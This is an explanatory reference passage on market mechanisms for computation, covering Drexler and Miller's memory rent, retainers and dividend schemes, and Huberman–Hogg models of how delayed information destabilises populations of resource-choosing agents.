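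More than thirty years later, *EIP-2593* (Finlay, 2020) proposed escalating bids for Ethereum, a blockchain whose users bid to get their transactions into the next block. Each user would set a starting price, a maximum price and the time when the bid would reach the maximum. A bid that started at 20 and reached 60 eight blocks later would rise by 5 a block. The maximum stops a bid from rising past the value of the transaction. But under the proposal winners pay their own bids, so users still have a reason to guess how low their bids can start and how slowly they can rise. Ethereum's register of proposals lists this one as stagnant.

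### Renting memory

Processor time disappears if nobody uses it, but a program can occupy memory indefinitely. Drexler and Miller therefore had landlords, the owners of storage, charge rent for it. Programs bid for blocks of memory at a price per unit of memory and time. The landlord accepts the highest bids first and stops at the first block that doesn't fit, and all the accepted bidders pay rent at the price bid for that block.

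Suppose a landlord has 10 units of memory, and four programs bid for 4 units at 9 per unit, 3 at 7, 2 at 5 and 2 at 4. The first three requests take up 9 units. The fourth doesn't fit, so the other three programs each pay its bid of 4 per unit. One unit, a tenth of the memory, stays empty, but the landlord can reduce this waste by limiting the size of each request. With 10 megabytes of memory and a limit of 100 kilobytes per request, at least 99% is in use whenever demand exceeds supply.

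Each tenant also names the rent at which it would rather leave. When a newcomer offers more than the lowest of these figures, the landlord asks the tenant that named it to raise it or leave. Tenants pay in advance, so that a program can't use memory and leave without paying. The landlord refunds any unused rent when a tenant leaves.

A busy program can pay its rent out of the fees it earns. A program that nobody has used yet may still be valuable, such as Drexler and Miller's example of one that holds plans for an asteroid impact. Such a program charges its clients a retainer, a regular fee for staying available. Its clients are the programs that hold a pointer to it, the reference they need to reach it. A program with neither earnings nor retainers runs out of money, and the landlord evicts it.

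Eviction serves as garbage collection, which clears memory that running programs can no longer reach. In an ordinary garbage collector, a pointer to a program either keeps it in memory unconditionally or has no effect on whether it stays. Drexler and Miller added a threshold pointer, whose holder pays rent up to a limit. If one client will pay up to 3 units and another up to 4, together they can keep a program whose rent is 6, though neither would do so alone.

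### Three unused programs on three machines

Rent also solves a problem that ordinary garbage collection handles badly when machines have different owners. For example, program A runs on one firm's machine and points to B on a second firm's machine. B points to C on a third firm's machine, and C points back to A. Nobody uses any of them, but the first machine's collector keeps A because C still points to it, and the other two collectors keep B and C for the same reason.

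One known remedy is to move all three programs to a single machine, where a collector can detect that nothing outside the loop points to them. But a firm may not want to move its program to a competitor's machine, because the competitor could inspect it.

Now suppose each program has 6 units of money and owes 1 unit of rent per period. A pays a retainer to B, B pays one to C, and C pays one to A. These payments move money around the loop without adding any. Together the three programs start with 18 units and pay 3 in rent each period, so they run out of money within six periods. The landlords then evict them. No firm has to reveal its program or know that the loop exists.

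If an outside client values A enough to pay 3 units a period, A can keep what it needs and pass the rest along, and all three programs survive. If nobody else wants the memory, the rent is zero and the unused programs stay, but they do no harm. The method is slow to remove only rich programs, which can keep paying rent long after they have stopped being useful.

The greater danger is evicting a program that somebody still needs. When a program can't pay its rent, it alerts its clients, which alert their own clients in turn until one of them can pay. The more programs the alert has to pass through, the longer this takes. Suppose an alert takes 1 millisecond to pass from one program to the next, and the money takes 1 millisecond per step to come back. If the nearest solvent program is six steps away, the round trip takes 12 milliseconds, and a landlord who gives only 10 milliseconds' notice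 will evict the program while its rent is on the way.

Drexler and Miller called this race the greatest problem with their alert mechanism. Programs could reduce the risk by holding more cash, but a simple safety margin makes things worse when programs form a loop, because each one adds a margin to its neighbour's request and the requests grow with every round. *Incentive Engineering* prints code for the alert procedure and notes that nobody had run it. A late payment matters much less if eviction moves a program to slower, cheaper storage instead of deleting it.

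The Internet Computer, a network that hosts programs called canisters, now uses a simpler form of rent. According to Internet Computer's *Cycles*, each canister has a balance from which the protocol regularly deducts charges for memory. When the balance falls below a threshold, the canister stops accepting new requests but still handles replies, which gives the owner time to add funds. When the balance reaches zero, the protocol deletes the canister's code and data. This system is good evidence that rent and eviction can work in practice, but it doesn't test the memory auction or the chain of retainers, because the protocol sets and collects the charges.

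### What a program can do with prices

Prices let a program weigh one resource against another. One example in *Markets and Computation* is caching, which means storing a result so that the program doesn't have to compute it again. A program should store the result if

cost of storage < request rate × cost of recomputation

with all three measured over the same period. Suppose clients ask for a result 5 times an hour and each computation costs 2 units. Recomputing it every time costs 10 units an hour. If storage costs 6 units an hour, the program should keep the result and save 4. If the price of memory then doubles, storage costs 12, and the program does better to delete the result and recompute it on request.

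A second result of the same size, with 20 requests an hour, would cost 40 units an hour to recompute, so it stays in memory at either price. The higher rent removes the less valuable result first, without a central manager comparing the two. If the cost of processor time later rises by half, recomputing the first result costs 15 units an hour, and it becomes worth storing again. The rule's accuracy depends on the estimate of future requests, and the rule leaves out the small cost of making the decision.

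Choosing where to keep a program works in the same way. Main memory is fast but expensive, while a disk is slow but cheap. Suppose main memory costs a program 8 units an hour and disk space costs 1, while its clients will pay an extra half unit per request for a quick answer. With 20 requests an hour, the program earns 10 extra units by staying in main memory and pays 7 more in rent, so it should stay. With 10 requests, it earns only 5 extra and should move to the disk. An operating system that allocated memory only by how often programs use it would not account for how much a quick answer is worth to the people waiting for it.

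### Business agents

Few programmers want to write a trading strategy into every program. *Markets and Computation* therefore introduces business agents, programs that trade on behalf of other programs. A programming environment would supply them by default. A simple program could then leave bidding, rent and retainers to its agents. Many programs could share the same agents and split the cost.

An agent could also choose how to do a task. Many programs need a lookup table, which finds the entry for a given key, such as the telephone number for a name. Some types of table use more memory and others more processor time, and the programmer normally picks one in advance. A lookup-table agent could instead supply a trial table that records how the client uses it, then switch to a more suitable type once a pattern emerges. It could switch again if memory became expensive, or adopt a type of table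 invented after the client program had started running.

A simple program that employs an agent needs a way to choose a good one. It could employ another agent to choose, but then it would have to choose that agent too. Miller and Drexler end the regress by starting each new program with a fixed adviser and relying on competition to weed out programs with bad advisers. Reputation services would help the advisers judge which agents to hire.

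The trading programs may not need to be very clever. Spencer Star ran double auctions, in which buyers raise their offers and sellers lower theirs until they meet, among programs that followed simple decision procedures. According to *Markets and Computation*, his markets were about as efficient as laboratory markets with human traders. That supports using simple agents to buy standard goods. The experiments didn't cover harder tasks, such as estimating how often clients will need a program next month or which supplier is reliable.

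### The cost of small trades

Even a shared agent uses processor time, which adds to the overhead that makes very small trades uneconomic. Drexler and Miller admitted that their memory rules had substantially more overhead than ordinary garbage collection. They wouldn't have used these rules for the tiny memory cells that a Lisp program constantly creates and discards, but they thought a whole Lisp system might rent memory as a single unit and manage it internally by conventional means.

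They proposed making smaller trades worthwhile by charging at random. Suppose processor time costs 2 units a millisecond, and a scheduler checks which small process is running at random moments, on average once every 100 milliseconds. It charges that process for the full 100 milliseconds, or 200 units. Over 10 seconds it makes about 100 checks. A process that runs for 100 milliseconds in that time owes 200 units. It has a 1% chance of being caught running at each check, so it can expect one charge on average, which is also 200 units. Most of the time, the process runs without any accounting. This is acceptable only if the sums are small enough that nobody minds being overcharged by chance.

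Terry Stanley suggested another saving. During the day, programs would skip accounting and keep only rough statistics of their work. At night, when processor time is cheap, they would replay the work in simulation with full accounting at daytime prices. They could then choose better data structures for the next day. This helps programs that do similar work each day, but not with decisions that have to be right the first time.

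### When several clients need one program

Drexler and Miller themselves saw a weakness in retainers. If several clients need the same program, each is better off if the others pay to keep it in memory. A client that pays has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, so in the long run it loses business to that competitor.

If a program splits its rent equally among its clients, some of them can shift part of their share onto the others. Suppose a program owes 30 units of rent and has three clients, B, C and D, which pay 10 each. C and D can set up a middleman, E, and reach the program through it. The program now has two clients, B and E, which pay 15 each. C and D split E's share and pay 7.5 each. To prevent this, the program would have to know which programs each client was acting for.

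Drexler and Miller proposed treating a retainer as an investment. The program first asks each client to estimate how many times it will use the program, then charges each a share of the retainer in proportion to its estimate. Every later use carries a surcharge, whoever the user is, and the program pays the surcharges out as dividends to the clients that paid the retainer.

Let *F* be the total retainer, *N*ⱼ the estimate of client *j*, and *N* the sum of all the estimates. If all the clients pay in full, client *j* pays *F* × *N*ⱼ/*N* now and receives a dividend of *F* × *N*ⱼ/*N*² each time anyone uses the program. The surcharge per use is the sum of these dividends, *F*/*N*.

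In Drexler and Miller's example, the retainer is 10. One client will use the program 5 times, and the others will also use it 5 times in total and have reported this correctly. The table shows what the first client pays in the long run, depending on the number it reports. The surcharges exclude the part that the client gets back as its own dividend.

| Uses the client reports | Retainer paid now | Surcharges paid to others | Dividends from others' uses | Net cost |
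|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 (the truth) | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 0.625 | 1.875 | 6.25 |

The honest client pays 5, which is half the retainer for half the uses. A client that reports zero to avoid the retainer ends up paying all of it through surcharges, and the others get back everything they invested. A client also gains nothing by setting up a middleman, because the shares depend on expected use, not on the number of clients.

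This is a clever answer to free riding, but it guarantees less than a second-price auction for a single item, in which an honest bid is best whatever the others do. Under this scheme, an honest estimate is best only if the other clients' reported total matches their actual use. If they reported 10 uses and made only 5, the first client would do best to report about 3.3. Drexler and Miller replied that a client would rarely know enough about the others to exploit their mistakes.

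The scheme also assumes that the surcharge doesn't affect demand. Suppose the first client reports 0.01 and the others all report zero. With a retainer of 10, the surcharge becomes 1,000 units per use. The first client would profit greatly if demand held steady, but real users would switch to a rival program. Even the moderate surcharge of 1 unit in the honest case will keep away a newcomer who values a use at only half a unit, although the program is already in memory and the rent is paid.

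In the basic scheme, dividends from old retainers never ended, so the surcharge grew with every round. Drexler and Miller fixed this by making each client's dividend shrink over time at a rate *W*. A client that uses the program *U* times a day should then report about *U*/*W* uses. With 3 uses a day and a *W* of 0.1 per day, it should report about 30. The client no longer has to forecast its use in the distant future.

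Honest bookkeeping is harder to secure, because the program that collects the surcharges has a financial reason to under-report its earnings and keep the difference. Drexler and Miller's first proposal was for programming environments to supply standard components that recognised and trusted one another. That may work where most programs use the same components, but it does not protect clients from a consultant that handles its accounts in its own way.

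Blockchain designers faced the same problem when they considered charging rent for stored data. Many people may use a single smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain. In *Attributing rent cost*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, one participant called the question of who should pay "the single major challenge remaining in designing rent schemes". If the issuer of a digital token pays, a malicious holder can split a balance across thousands of accounts for a one-off fee and leave the issuer paying rent on them indefinitely. Another suggestion was a tip jar that anyone could pay into, but each user could then wait for somebody else to pay.

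Several participants preferred to divide the data so that each user paid to store their own balance. This removes the shared bill, but a user can end up with two records. Suppose Zachary's record of 20 tokens goes into hibernation because nobody has paid for it, and then Bob sends him 10 more. The system creates a new record, and somebody has to write rules for merging it with the old one. Token balances can be added together, but more complex programs may have no obvious rule.

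Rootstock's *Simpler Persistent Storage Rent* considers a charge on every operation that the contract would collect to pay its rent. This resembles Drexler and Miller's surcharge without the estimates or the dividends. But the contract's author has to set the method of payment at the start, before knowing whether enough people will use the contract to cover the rent. The dividend scheme handles that uncertainty better, because clients provide the money in advance and the surcharge is based on their own forecasts.

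Dividing the storage is therefore simpler when each user's data can stand alone. The dividend scheme is most useful for a program that can't be split, such as a shared database or the asteroid plans, if clients can forecast their use and check the program's accounts. Without those checks, the scheme prevents clients from avoiding payment, but the program may keep their money.

### Why nobody had built one by 1988

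*Markets and Computation* asks why no agoric system existed yet if markets among programs were such a good idea. Miller and Drexler's first explanation was that programmers had not needed one. Better tools and encapsulation had allowed one person, or a few people who trusted each other, to write ever larger programs, and they could coordinate their software without prices.

Markets were also of little use in small systems, because accounting and negotiation used more resources than they saved. As a system grew gradually, its designers could manage without a market at each step. To trade safely, a program needed either a certain complexity or a trustworthy business agent, and neither was available at the start.

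Miller and Drexler suspected that culture played a part too. The large research networks of the time served universities and governments, where people earned a reputation by giving useful software away and so had less reason to charge for it than commercial programmers did.

This account explains how agoric systems could be a good idea and still be absent, but they would also be absent if the overhead were too high at any scale. Miller and Drexler made a prediction that separates the two explanations. They expected the advantages of markets to grow as networks became larger and more diverse, and as "automated programming systems" took over some of the work of writing software. They thought such systems would at first be poor at planning and would need markets more than human programmers did.

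## What happens when many agents choose resources on late and imperfect information?

Huberman and Hogg's model shows how outdated information can keep a whole population of agents far from a good allocation of resources, even when every agent chooses sensibly.

In the earlier example, 99 jobs share two machines, one twice as fast as the other. Suppose a status board shows 60 jobs on the fast machine and 39 on the slow one, with delays of 30 and 39. Every job on the slow machine has a reason to move. If all 39 do so before the board changes, the fast machine has 99 jobs and a delay of 49.5, while the slow one is idle. Once the board updates, every job has a reason to go to the slow machine, and if they all go, the delay there is 99. The jobs overshoot, even though each responds correctly to the board, because the board can't show what the other jobs are about to do.

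### How the model works

The model tracks one number, *f*, the share of agents using resource 1, while the rest use resource 2. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, on average α times per unit of time. When it does, it chooses resource 1 with probability ρ, whichever resource it is using.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 agents use resource 1, ρ is 0.8, and a tenth of the agents reconsider in the next second. Of the 60 agents on resource 1 that reconsider, 12 leave. Of the 40 on resource 2 that reconsider, 32 switch to resource 1. Resource 1 gains 20 agents, a tenth of the gap between its current 600 and the 800 it would have if every agent reconsidered.

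In general, a fraction αΔt of the agents reconsider during a short time Δt. The share that joins resource 1 is (1 − *f*)ραΔt, and the share that leaves is *f*(1 − ρ)αΔt. Subtracting one from the other leaves (ρ − *f*)αΔt, so the share changes at the rate

d*f*/d*t* = −α(*f* − ρ)

The share always moves towards ρ, and it moves faster when α is larger.

The value of ρ depends on the payoffs of the two resources, *G*₁ and *G*₂, which change with the number of users. An agent sees each payoff with a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, the model's measure of uncertainty. The agent picks whichever resource looks better, so

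ρ = ½[1 + erf((*G*₁ − *G*₂)/2σ)]

Here erf is the error function, a standard function in statistics that rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0. If the payoffs are equal, ρ is ½ and the agent is equally likely to choose either resource. If resource 1 pays 0.5 more, an agent with σ = 0.25 chooses it 92% of the time, while an agent with σ = 1 chooses it only 64% of the time.

The last ingredient is the information delay τ. Agents at time *t* judge the payoffs by the share at time *t* − τ, so the equation becomes

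d*f*/d*t* = −α[*f*(*t*) − ρ(*f*(*t* − τ))]

### A worked example

*Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* supplies payoffs to try this on. The figures worked out from them here are this reference's own calculation. Resource 1 pays

*G*₁ = 4 + 7*f* − 5.333*f*²

and resource 2 pays 7 minus 3 times its own share of users:

*G*₂ = 7 − 3(1 − *f*) = 4 + 3*f*

Resource 2 gets worse as more agents use it. Resource 1 improves at first, like a service that benefits from having more users, and then becomes crowded once about 66% of the agents are on it.

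The difference between the payoffs is 4*f* − 5.333*f*², which is zero when *f* = 0.75. Both resources then have a payoff of 6.25, and no agent gains by switching. The payoffs are also equal at *f* = 0, when every agent uses resource 2 and gets 4, but the population doesn't stay there because once a few agents try resource 1, its payoff is higher and others follow.

With these payoffs, 75% is also the best share for the population as a whole. The average payoff is

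*f* × *G*₁ + (1 − *f*) × *G*₂ = 4 + 3*f* + 4*f*² − 5.333*f*³

which reaches its maximum of 6.25 at *f* = 0.75. This is a convenient property of the example. As with Wellman's shippers, an equilibrium can be worse than the best allocation.

With some uncertainty (σ = 0.25) and no delay, the share of agents on resource 1 settles at about 0.70, where *f* = ρ, because as many agents then join resource 1 as leave it. Resource 1's payoff is 0.19 higher than resource 2's there, but errors keep 30% of the agents on resource 2. The average payoff is 6.23, only 0.3% below the maximum. With σ = 1, the share settles at about 0.62 and the average payoff is 6.13, about 2% below the maximum. As σ grows further, the share approaches one half because agents choose almost at random.

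### How long a delay can the population tolerate?

A delay doesn't move the rest point, because if the share has been 0.70 for a long time, an old report is as good as a new one. The delay matters when something disturbs the population.

Suppose the share rises slightly above its rest point, by an amount *x*. Agents that learn of this find resource 1 less attractive, and ρ falls by *b* times *x*. The number *b* measures how strongly the agents react. With σ = 0.25 it is about 3.4, so if the share is one percentage point too high, the probability of choosing resource 1 drops by 3.4 points. For small disturbances, the equation becomes

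d*x*/d*t* = −α[*x*(*t*) + *b* × *x*(*t* − τ)]

The first term in the brackets pulls the share back towards its rest point. The second term does the same if the report is fresh, but it may push the wrong way if the report is old, because agents may still be reacting to news that the share was above 0.70 after it has fallen below.

If *b* is less than 1, the first term always wins and disturbances die out, whatever the delay. If *b* is greater than 1, they die out only while the delay is shorter than

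τ = arccos(−1/*b*) / (α√(*b*² − 1))

This threshold comes from trying a solution of the form *e*^(λ*t*), with λ constant, and finding the delay at which it neither grows nor shrinks. It is a special case of the stability condition in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, which allows agents to use several different delays.

With σ = 0.25, the threshold delay is 0.57/α. If agents reconsider once a minute on average, the rest point becomes unstable when their reports are more than about 34 seconds old. With σ = 1, *b* is about 0.70, so no delay makes the rest point unstable.

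### From damped swings to chaos

With σ = 0.25 and a delay below about 0.1/α, a disturbed population returns smoothly to its rest point. Between 0.1/α and 0.57/α, it goes through damped oscillation, overshooting the rest point by less each time. Above 0.57/α, small swings grow until they reach a steady size and repeat. Just above this threshold, each full swing takes about 1.9/α, a little more than three times the delay.

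The swings grow because agents act as a herd, although none of them copies another. They all read similar reports, which make the same resource look best until news of the crowding arrives. By then many more agents have switched to it, and they will all leave when the next report comes.

Longer delays can produce chaos, irregular movement that never settles into a repeating pattern. The equation contains nothing random, but tiny differences in the starting share grow until long-range prediction is useless. In one calculation in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, with α = 1 and σ = 0.25, nearly all the agents began with reports 5 time units old, almost nine times the threshold. The share of agents on resource 1 swung chaotically at first.

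In a more extreme version of the model, all agents reconsider at once, in rounds, and see only the previous round's share. The new share is then ρ calculated from the old one. With σ = 0.25 and 72% of the agents starting on resource 1, the share goes to 63%, 88%, 5%, 69%, 73%, 59%, 92%, 1%, 54% and 96%. After four rounds it is within one percentage point of the rest point, but it then moves away. It eventually falls into a cycle of about 50%, 97% and almost zero.

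Over that cycle, the agents earn an average of about 5.2, a sixth less than the maximum. The reports are accurate apart from small errors, but the agents would do better to ignore them and toss coins. Half would then be on each resource, and they would earn 5.83.

Whether the shares can vary irregularly also depends on the shape of the payoffs. If a resource always gets worse with more users, a higher share in one round leads to a lower share in the next, so the version with rounds can only settle down or alternate between two values. The irregular sequence above is possible because resource 1's payoff is about as low when it is empty as resource 2's is when it is full. After a round in which nearly everyone has left resource 1, agents see no difference between the two and split evenly.

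*Managing Information in Queues* (2016) finds a similar threshold in a model of customers who choose between two queues using old information about them. Below a critical delay the queues balance, and above it they rise and fall out of step with each other. Numerical runs with a constant delay produced only one stable cycle, even when the delay was far above the threshold. The swings therefore don't depend on Huberman and Hogg's particular equation, but chaos seems to require more special conditions.

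### The equation against simulated agents

The equation treats the population as a smooth quantity, but a real population consists of separate programs that reconsider their choices at random moments. In a large population, the random moves largely cancel out. One agent's move changes the share by a percentage point when there are 100 agents, but by only a hundredth of a point when there are 10,000.

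The equation had already produced stable populations, damped and persistent oscillations, and chaos when Jeffrey Kephart joined Hogg and Huberman to test it in *Dynamics of Computational Ecosystems* (1989). They showed that the behavior of simulated agents matched the equation, according to Billard's *Learning in Multi-Level Stochastic Games with Delayed Information* (1995).

Billard also credits them with a warning about averaging simulations of unstable populations. Researchers usually average many runs to remove noise. But random events shift the timing of the swings slightly in each run, so after a while one run is at its peak when another is at its lowest point. The average then flattens out and looks like a stable population even though every run is still swinging, so each run has to be compared with the theory separately.

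Noise also hides damped oscillation. Billard simulated two agents that learn from gains and losses. At shorter delays, the equations predicted swings that fade away, but the simulated agents mostly showed irregular noise. Someone watching a real system might therefore see no clear warning before the delay crosses the threshold.

Agreement between an equation and simulated agents is good evidence that the mathematics is right, but weaker evidence that the equation describes working computer systems, because the simulated agents follow the rules the equation assumes.

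### Why better information can make things worse

The threshold depends heavily on uncertainty. The table gives the results for the same payoffs and several values of σ.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Share on resource 1 at rest | Average payoff at rest | Delay above which the rest point is unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 6.25 | Any delay |
| 0.1 | 73% | 6.25 | 0.19/α |
| 0.25 | 70% | 6.23 | 0.57/α |
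| 0.5 | 67% | 6.20 | 1.8/α |
| 1 | 62% | 6.13 | None |

When agents estimate payoffs accurately, a tiny difference in payoff sends almost all of them to the same resource. Larger errors spread the agents out and weaken this reaction. When σ is about 0.75 or higher, the rest point stays stable however long the delay, and average payoff falls by only about 1.5%, compared with a sixth in the version with rounds.

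A designer who can't shorten the delay might therefore try adding noise to the reports. The noise has to differ for each agent, because if everyone receives the same wrong report, they all make the same mistake and still move together.

Each owner would also have a reason to reduce their agent's uncertainty, even though uncertainty can stabilise the population. At σ = 1, resource 1 yields 6.29 at the rest point, while the average agent receives 6.13. A single agent with better estimates could stay on resource 1 and receive the higher payoff without noticeably affecting the others. If every owner improved their agent's estimates for this reason, σ would fall and the swings could return.

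Billard found a similar trade-off in his learning model, in which agents could respond more strongly to successes or to failures. The settings that made oscillation less likely also made the agents more likely to settle on a worse result. His model has only two agents and a different decision rule, so the trade-off probably isn't specific to the payoffs in the table.

### Why faster agents make the same delay more dangerous

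The threshold for σ = 0.25 can also be written as ατ = 0.57. It depends on the delay multiplied by the re-evaluation rate, which is the average number of times an agent reconsiders before news of a change reaches it.

Suppose reports are 10 seconds old. If agents reconsider once a minute, ατ is 0.17 and disturbances fade. If they reconsider every 10 seconds, ατ is 1 and usage swings persistently. The swings start to persist when agents reconsider about once every 17 seconds.

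At the slower rate, only about 15% of the agents reconsider during the 10 seconds it takes for news to arrive. At the faster rate, about 63% do, and most of them may have moved to a resource that is already full.

Billard found the same relationship in his learning model, where the agents' speed is the size of the step by which they adjust their behaviour. In one case, the equations began to oscillate persistently at a delay of 106 time units. When he halved the step size, this threshold rose to 218. A formula based on small disturbances had predicted thresholds of 102 and 203.

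This is one reason to be careful about applying experience with people to programs. A commuter who chooses a route once a day from a traffic report an hour old has an ατ of about 0.04. A program that reconsiders 100 times a second, using a report a tenth of a second old, has an ατ of 10. A population of such programs is much more likely to swing than a population of such commuters, even though the programs' reports are 36,000 times fresher.

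Slowing the agents down also delays their response to failures. If resource 1 fails and every agent learns of it immediately, the share still using it halves every 0.69/α, where α is the rate at which agents reconsider their choice. That is about 42 seconds if they reconsider once a minute and 7 seconds if they reconsider every 10 seconds. An individual owner may also want a fast agent, because the first to notice an empty machine can use it before the others arrive. As with uncertainty, a choice that benefits each owner can make the population unstable.

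### Resources that work better with more users

Some resources, such as a shared store of computed results, become more useful as more agents add to them. Suppose agents choose between two such stores, and a fraction *f* of them use store 1. Each user of store 1 gets a benefit of 4 + 4*f*, and each user of store 2 gets 4 + 3(1 − *f*). If everyone uses store 1, each agent gets 8, and if everyone uses store 2, each gets 7.

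With perfect information, store 1 gives a higher payoff only when more than three sevenths of the agents (about 43%) already use it. A population that starts below that point moves to store 2 and stays there. An agent that tries store 1 on its own gets a payoff of about 4 and goes back. Fresher reports don't help, because they correctly show that store 2 is currently better.

The population can then move to the better store, store 1, only if enough agents happen to try it at the same time. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of being at store 1 by mistake at any given moment. The chance that more than 43% of them are there together is about 1 in 600 for 10 agents, 1 in 17,000 for 20, and 1 in 78 million for 40.

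In *Persistence of nonoptimal strategies*, Ceccatto and Huberman (1989) analysed this kind of trap in open computational systems and found that the inferior states last so long that they are effectively stable. The population rarely moves to the best state, but when it does, it moves extremely fast. In the two-store example, each agent that switches after the 43% mark makes store 1 more attractive to the rest.

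Huberman and Glance's *Beliefs and Cooperation* uses a related model to connect these traps with the effects of delay. Its agents decide whether to contribute to something that benefits the whole group. For example, an agent might give up 1 unit to produce 3, which 10 agents share equally. The contributor gets back only 0.3, so it loses 0.7 in the short term. If all 10 contribute, each gains 2.

The agents believe that others will imitate them to some extent. Those with what Huberman and Glance call bandwagon expectations think their influence grows with the number of agents already contributing. A small enough group of these agents has two stable states, one with much more cooperation than the other. The group switches suddenly to the better state, after a wait that grows exponentially with the size of the group.

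Agents with opportunistic expectations think that nobody will notice a little free riding once most of the group contributes. Long delays make the more cooperative state unstable for these agents, and the group's behavior oscillates, with bursts of chaos. Delay is therefore most harmful when agents want to leave a popular choice, while the greater danger when they want to join it is that they all stay with the wrong one.

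### What the assumptions leave out

The model has a fixed population, and every agent always uses one of two resources. An agent that leaves one therefore adds to the load on the other. In an open system, the agent could wait, give up or take its work elsewhere, and new agents could arrive. Payoffs in the model also depend on the share of agents using each resource, so 70% of 100 agents crowd a resource as much as 70% of 100,000. A real machine has a fixed capacity, so its owner needs to know how many agents will come as well as how they will divide between machines.

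The model also has no prices. An agent chooses a resource using an old report of crowding and then has to accept whatever crowding it finds. In a market, it might arrive at a busy machine, see that the current price is high, and turn back, but the model doesn't allow that correction. A price that takes a minute to reach the agent is also an old report, though, and many agents can rush to a resource that was recently cheap just as they can to one that was recently empty.

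The agents also act on each report without considering that others will act on it too. A cleverer agent might expect the others to follow the report and so choose the busier resource. If all the agents reason this way, they crowd onto that resource. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) tests this with 50 language-model agents that choose between two roads. A road used by *n* of *N* commuters takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. Journeys take 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and average about 86 minutes if 45 take one road and 5 take the other.

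In one version, the agents learned which road had been less crowded the day before and that many drivers were expected to switch to it. The agents tended to avoid that road, while people who received the same message took it. Both groups could consider how others might react, but the agents still tended to make the same choice as one another. This test used one small model, so other models may respond differently.

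The model's agents are also identical, with the same needs, re-evaluation rate, delay and spread of errors. This excludes jobs that can run on only one of the machines and would stay there whatever the report showed. It also excludes a mixture of fast and slow agents, or of agents that follow the latest report and agents that distrust it. *Queues with Delayed Information* (2022) studies how customers' decision rule affects the critical delay, so the threshold of 0.57/α applies to one decision rule and one set of payoffs.

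Of these assumptions, the one that agents are identical may contribute most to herding. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes earlier work on a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too full. Simple agents with varied strategies kept attendance near the bar's capacity, while agents that reasoned alike alternately overcrowded it and left it empty. Language-model agents coordinated no better than people or simple baselines. Variety can also develop within a population. In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), Hogg and Huberman rewarded agents for following effective strategies, and an almost uniform population became diverse enough to stabilize.

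## Can a population of agents stabilise itself?

The reward mechanism in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* lets agents change both which resource they use and how they use information. A strategy is a rule for using reports of how well each resource is doing. One strategy might use the latest report, and another a 20-minute-old report. No agent knows in advance which strategy is best, but agents can switch to strategies that have earned high rewards, so no central controller has to choose the mix of strategies.

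### How rewards create diversity

Each agent reconsiders its strategy at random moments, on average γ times per unit of time. These moments are separate from the ones at which it reconsiders its resource. It picks strategy *s* with probability

ηₛ = (total payoff of the agents using *s*) / (total payoff of all agents)

so the share of agents using that strategy, *f*ₛ, changes at the rate

d*f*ₛ/d*t* = −γ(*f*ₛ − ηₛ)

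Suppose 80% of the agents use strategy A and earn 5 each, while 20% use B and earn 6 each. The average payoff is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2, and B's users account for 1.2 of it, or 23%. An agent that reconsiders therefore picks B with probability 23%, so B's share rises from 20% and keeps rising as long as B has the higher payoff.

The equation for resource use keeps its earlier form, except that agents with different strategies now react to reports of different ages:

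d*f*/d*t* = −α[*f* − Σₛ *f*ₛ ρ(*f*(*t* − τₛ))]

*Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* gives a solution of these equations for 100 strategies whose delays are spread evenly between 5 and 45 time units. The payoffs are those of the earlier worked example, with α = 1, γ = 1 and σ = 0.25. At the start, 99% of the agents have the shortest delay. The share of agents using resource 1 swings chaotically at first, then settles at its rest point.

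All the other strategies in this run use older information than the one nearly everyone started with, and a population using any single one of them would be unstable. They help stabilise the mixed population because their information differs in age. Suppose usage rises and falls in a 12-minute cycle. Agents with reports 5 minutes old and agents with reports 11 minutes old see opposite points in the cycle, so when one group moves to resource 1, the other moves away from it, and their moves partly cancel.

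Rewards favour this variety while the swings last. A report exactly one cycle old, 12 minutes here, matches the present. Agents that use it choose well, so their strategy gains users, which breaks up the cycle.

Stability also depends on agents picking strategies in proportion to payoff. If every agent that reconsidered switched to the highest-earning strategy, the population would become uniform again.

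### Bursts of instability

The equations describe an infinitely large population. When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 agents with the same 100 strategies, the share on resource 1 usually stayed close to its predicted value. But at irregular intervals it fluctuated widely before settling again. In this simulation, 80% of the agents started with the shortest delay, and no strategy could fall below five agents.

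The bursts occur because many different strategy mixes are stable. Once usage is steady, an old report is as useful as a new one, and every strategy earns its users the same payoff. A strategy with 30% of the users then earns 30% of the total payoff, so ηₛ equals *f*ₛ and rewards no longer change the mix. Agents keep switching, though, and the mix drifts at random until it can no longer hold usage steady.

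A simpler simulation had 2,000 agents and three strategies, which used information with delays of 0, 3 and 5. The paper's stability condition implies that the rest point is stable whenever more than about 35% of the agents have current information, regardless of which strategies the other agents use. Below that level, stability depends on how the other agents divide between the two older reports. Youssefmir and Huberman plotted the mix of strategies before and during one burst. The mix moved around within the stable region, crossed the boundary, and returned once the swings had made some strategies more profitable than others.

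In this simulation, when the switching rate γ was 0.2, agents reconsidered their strategy about once for every five times they reconsidered their resource, and bursts were frequent but short. At γ = 0.01, bursts were rarer but lasted longer. Faster switching corrects a bad mix of strategies sooner, but it also speeds up the drift that produces one. Stopping the switching would end the drift, but the population could no longer adapt if the payoffs changed.

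### Why more agents don't prevent the bursts

In a large population, agents' random moves between resources largely cancel out. If chance still puts a few too many agents on resource 1, the crowding lowers its payoff and some of them leave.

Nothing pulls the strategy mix back in the same way. Suppose half of 2,000 agents use current reports and all strategies have equal payoffs. Chance typically moves that share up or down by about 1.6 percentage points in the time it takes each agent to reconsider its strategy once on average. After 100 such periods, the share has typically moved about 16 points, enough to take it from 50% to the edge of the region where stability is certain. With 200,000 agents, each step is a tenth of the size, and the same drift takes about 10,000 periods. A larger population therefore has longer stable periods, but its strategy mix still drifts towards the boundary.

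Agents that sometimes pick a strategy at random pull the population towards an equal mix of strategies, which can make it more or less stable. Youssefmir and Huberman point out that this causes more bursts if the equal mix is unstable. In their three-strategy example the equal mix is stable, so a little random choice should help.

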